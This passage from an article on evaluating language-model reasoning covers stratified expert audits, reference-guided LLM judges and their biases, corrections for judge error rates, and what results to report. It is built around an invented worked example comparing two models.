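4. Multiply the share of sound solutions in each cell by the size of the cell, and add up the results.

This weighted estimate will be right on average even if the matching score separates sound from faulty solutions badly. In that case, the cells will have similar fault rates and the sampling will save little work.

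Hiding the scores matters because people tend to favour a verdict they have already seen. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a page by a university researcher, cites an experiment in which people usually agreed with a system's assessment when they saw it first, even when it was wrong.

Showing the experts the reference solution, as ProcessBench did, can both help and bias them, so the choice is harder. One compromise is to have them mark the steps without it, then again with it, and keep both sets of marks. *QEDBENCH*, a 2026 study of university-level proofs, told its graders to give full credit to any complete proof, including one that uses a different approach. It assigned two experts to each problem whenever possible and brought in a third when they disagreed. Its 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours on the work.

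The experts should also record how serious each fault is, because a single label of "faulty" would not distinguish a rounding slip from a wrong method. *QEDBENCH* used a scale on which a fundamental logical failure earned 0.25 and a lapse in the exposition earned 0.9.

Some solutions will remain undecided. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected three expert judgments on each of 1,200 responses, mostly about finance, and excluded the 14% that had no consensus or a consensus of "not sure". It is safer for an audit to calculate the total twice, counting the undecided solutions first as sound and then as faulty. If 14% of all solutions were undecided, the two totals would differ by 14 percentage points, more than many of the gaps between models.

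### A worked example

In this invented example, two models each answer 1,000 questions. Model A gets 900 right and model B gets 860 right, but the reasoning behind B's right answers matches the reference reasoning far more often. Experts read 60 right answers from each cell.

| Cell, right answers only | Solutions | Faulty among 60 read | Estimated sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high match | 540 | 3 (5%) | 513 |
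| A, low match | 360 | 12 (20%) | 288 |
| B, high match | 774 | 6 (10%) | 697 |
| B, low match | 86 | 18 (30%) | 60 |

The estimated share of sound solutions is (513 + 288) ÷ 1,000 = 80.1% for A and 75.7% for B, so this measure ranks the models in the same order as accuracy. The match score was useful for choosing which solutions to read, because in both models low-match solutions were at least three times as likely to contain a fault as high-match ones. But it was a bad guide to which model was better, since A's solutions had fewer faults than B's in both the high-match and low-match groups.

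The weighting makes a large difference. Of the 120 solutions from each model, 15 of A's and 24 of B's were faulty. Without weighting, these counts would give estimates of 78.8% sound solutions for A and 68.8% for B. The gap would be 10 points instead of 4.4, because B's small low-match cell would count as much as its large high-match one.

The sample is too small to settle the order. If N is the number of questions and cell c has N_c solutions, n_c of them read and a share f_c of those faulty, the margin of error for the gap is

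1.96 × √(sum over the four cells of (N_c ÷ N)² × f_c × (1 − f_c) ÷ n_c)

which comes to 7.6 points. The gap could plausibly be anything from 3 points in B's favour to 12 in A's. A's low-match cell alone could change the result. If 32% of it were faulty instead of 20%, the two models would be level, and 12 faults in 60 readings are barely compatible with a rate that high.

To bring the margin down to 4.4 points, the experts would have to read all 86 solutions in B's low-match cell and about 180 in each of the other three cells, 626 in total. They could get the same margin with 560 readings by reading more from B's high-match cell, which contributes 60% of the squared error. They would then read about 245 solutions there, 150 in A's low-match cell, 125 in A's high-match cell, and 40 in B's low-match cell.

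Even then, if the true gap were 4.4 points, the measured gap would exceed its margin only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the gap would take about twice as many readings under this formula. For a claim about these 1,000 questions alone, the formula somewhat overstates the margin, because reading a large part of a cell leaves less of it unknown. A claim about similar questions in general also has to account for the uncertainty from which questions were chosen.

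Answers marked wrong add nothing to the estimate unless the grader made mistakes. A has 100 of them and B has 140. If experts found that 10% of B's were correct and soundly reasoned, B would gain 14 solutions, or 1.4 points, so those cells are worth sampling too.

### Giving a judge the reference

An LLM judge can read all 1,000 solutions in place of the experts, but its accuracy depends heavily on the information it is given. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells, of which only 20.4% were right. The judges did very badly without the answer key, and losing the key mattered far more than which judge did the grading. When so few answers are right, even modest leniency ruins the result, because a judge that accepted 30% of the wrong answers would accept more wrong answers than there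 were right ones.

Krumdick and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how much a reference adds to a judge's agreement with the experts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The figures below cover five judges on questions that GPT-4o could answer.

| Reference given to the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified by people | 0.61 |
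| None | 0.46 |
| Altered by a person to be wrong | 0.21 |

A slightly wrong reference was worse than none. This matters in practice because 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that Krumdick and colleagues took from MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. They recommend at least verifying every reference. A model's answer, once verified, did nearly as well as one written by a person, so a person doesn't have to write the reference from scratch.

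A human-written reference helped most on questions the judge could not answer. When GPT-4o judged which of two responses to such a question was correct, its kappa was 0.30 without a reference, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference and 0.83 with a human-written one. With human references, even the worst judge beat every similarity score tested, including BLEU, ROUGE and the cosine similarity of sentence vectors.

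Judges don't always follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the wrong ones. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than chance, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A judge with GPT-4o's weakness might also reject a correct answer that conflicts with its training.

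All of this concerns whether a response is correct, and a question usually has one correct answer. But the steps can be written in many acceptable ways, and a reference that shows only one of them can make judging worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) asked judges to find errors in news summaries. Giving the judges the original article made their complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested fast judging models, and a reference brought most of them level with a much larger judge on questions with checkable answers. But on a set of tasks with precise instructions, one model's accuracy was 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist. Neither study tested reasoning steps, but both suggest that a judge given a reference solution will sometimes mistake a different route for an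 error.

The instructions to the judge can reduce this risk. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models choose the better of two responses to general instructions. The models agreed with people 73.7% of the time without a reference, 77.7% when told to pick the response more similar to the reference, and 79.1% when told to use the reference as a guide to quality and factual accuracy. The difference between the last two is small, perhaps because the "guide" prompt also discouraged content that went beyond the reference.

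Recent graders of mathematical proofs go further. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, prompts its judge to map the steps of a different valid method to equivalent points in the marking scheme. A prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) puts mathematical validity first and calls the reference "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity". In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych let a judge compare a step with several reference steps at once, with the question, or with the model's other steps, so a step can count as correct without a counterpart in the reference. They tested this only with clean references.

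A marking scheme may help a judge more than the solution itself. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), experts graded 435 proofs from 0 to 7, with instructions to credit valid alternative methods. The table shows how far four judges' grades were from the experts' on average.

| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
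|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

A language model had written the grading schemes from the reference solutions, so they contained much the same mathematics, arranged as points to award and deduct. The experts also graded with these schemes, which favours the judges that had them. When the reference was added to the scheme, all six judges gave higher scores on average. This is some evidence against the worry that references make judges too strict, but the average can hide unfair treatment of the few proofs that take a different route from the reference.

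In the worked example, such treatment could reverse the order of A and B. Suppose a judge catches 70% of the faulty solutions in every cell but is biased against unfamiliar routes, so it wrongly flags 10% of the sound solutions with a high match and 30% of those with a low match. It would then pass 69.3% of A's solutions and 70.0% of B's, although the experts' readings put A ahead.

If the judge's error rates are known, they can be corrected for. Let q be the share of solutions the judge flags, t the share of faulty ones it catches and f the share of sound ones it wrongly flags. Then

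share faulty = (q − f) ÷ (t − f)

In A's low-match cell, the judge flags 38%, so the formula gives (0.38 − 0.30) ÷ (0.70 − 0.30) = 20%, which is correct. Using the high-match cell's 10% rate in place of 30% would give 47%, so the error rates have to come from expert readings in each cell. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into its estimates and extends this to judges that are more reliable on some outputs than on others.

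Experts are still a better standard than models for grading hard proofs. In the olympiad study by Ospanov and colleagues, the two experts agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models agreed with the expert grades.

### Other remedies and what they cost

Extra references can cover more wordings and routes, but they take a long time to produce. Krumdick and colleagues needed about an hour to write, clean and verify each finance question and its answer. At that rate, two more references for each of 1,000 questions could take up to 2,000 hours, though less if the questions already exist. ROSCOE's annotators took two and a half minutes per solution on mostly simple problems. At that speed, two experts who each read the 626 solutions in the worked example would need about 52 hours between them. Proofs take much longer. For a single comparison of two models, the audit is probably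 the better use of the time, while extra references are more worthwhile when many models will be scored on the same test.

Checking exact intermediate values suits numerical problems that a program can generate. On the 300 expert-labelled responses, Gull and colleagues found that matching values alone had an F1 of 0.926 for detecting which milestones a response reached, and 0.958 when an LLM judge also checked the unmatched ones. They used the same responses to adjust the evaluator, so these figures may be slightly high. Most of the work comes before testing, because the 150 templates went through six rounds of expert review. After that, generating new problems takes almost no work. The method still can't detect a misstated rule, and a solution that skips an intermediate value loses credit for it.

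Of these remedies, only formal checking can establish that a step follows, and it accepts any valid route. It works best when the model writes in a formal language from the start. In 2025, Ma and colleagues described automatic translation from ordinary mathematical prose as brittle, though current models may do better. Even a highly capable translator could repair a gap in the written proof, and the formal version would then pass although the original was incomplete. Someone therefore has to check that the translation keeps each step as the model wrote it.

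An LLM judge with a reference is the least expensive option for free text. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, adding a reference raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on reasoning questions from 77.1% to 85.7% and used about one and a half times the computation. Letting the model reason first, without a reference, raised accuracy to 96.1% and used about two and a half times the computation. So a judge should reason before giving a verdict, whether or not it has a reference.

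### What to report

Separate averages for accuracy and matching don't show how the two are related. If 60% of a model's answers are right and 50% of its solutions match well, the share of solutions that do both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Papers should include a cross-table of the two measures for each model and, if possible, the solutions themselves.

A reference-based score also needs enough detail for someone else to interpret it:

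- who or what wrote the references, whether they knew the answer, and how many errors a check found
- the matching rule, its threshold, and whether the score divides by the model's steps or the reference's
- which text was scored, the average number of steps, the prompt and the output limit
- how many responses were empty or had no readable answer
- the results of the tests with paraphrases, other routes, planted errors and padding, and the chance floor for each model

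An LLM judge can give the same wrong verdict every time, so consistent verdicts don't show that it is correct. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman et al., 2026) derives a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" from a large study of judges' agreement, consistency and bias. Papers should at least report how often the judge agrees with experts, separately for high-match and low-match solutions.

Margins of error should allow for problems that come from the same template, as in FinChain and EngTrace. If N problems come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

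N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent problems. With EngTrace's 2,250 problems in groups of 15, a correlation of 0.5 would leave the equivalent of about 280. Gull and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating their intervals over templates. They also report the share of templates on which a model solved all 15 problems, which can separate models that accuracy cannot. GPT-5.4 mini and Muse Glimmer 30B both had an accuracy of 0.969, but GPT-5.4 mini solved every problem on 72% of the templates and Muse Glimmer on 81%. With 11 models there are also 55 pairs to compare, and about three would appear to differ at the usual 5% level even if all the models were equally good, so the tests need a correction for that.

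A short report on the invented models could read:

Model A answered 90.0% of 1,000 questions correctly and model B 86.0%. The reasoning closely matched the reference in 60% of A's correct answers and 90% of B's. Experts who could not see the scores read 240 correct answers. For each model, they read 60 that closely matched the reference and 60 that did not. We estimate from their readings that 80.1% of A's solutions and 75.7% of B's are sound. The difference of 4.4 points is smaller than its margin of error of 7.6, so we cannot tell from these readings which model produces sound solutions more often.
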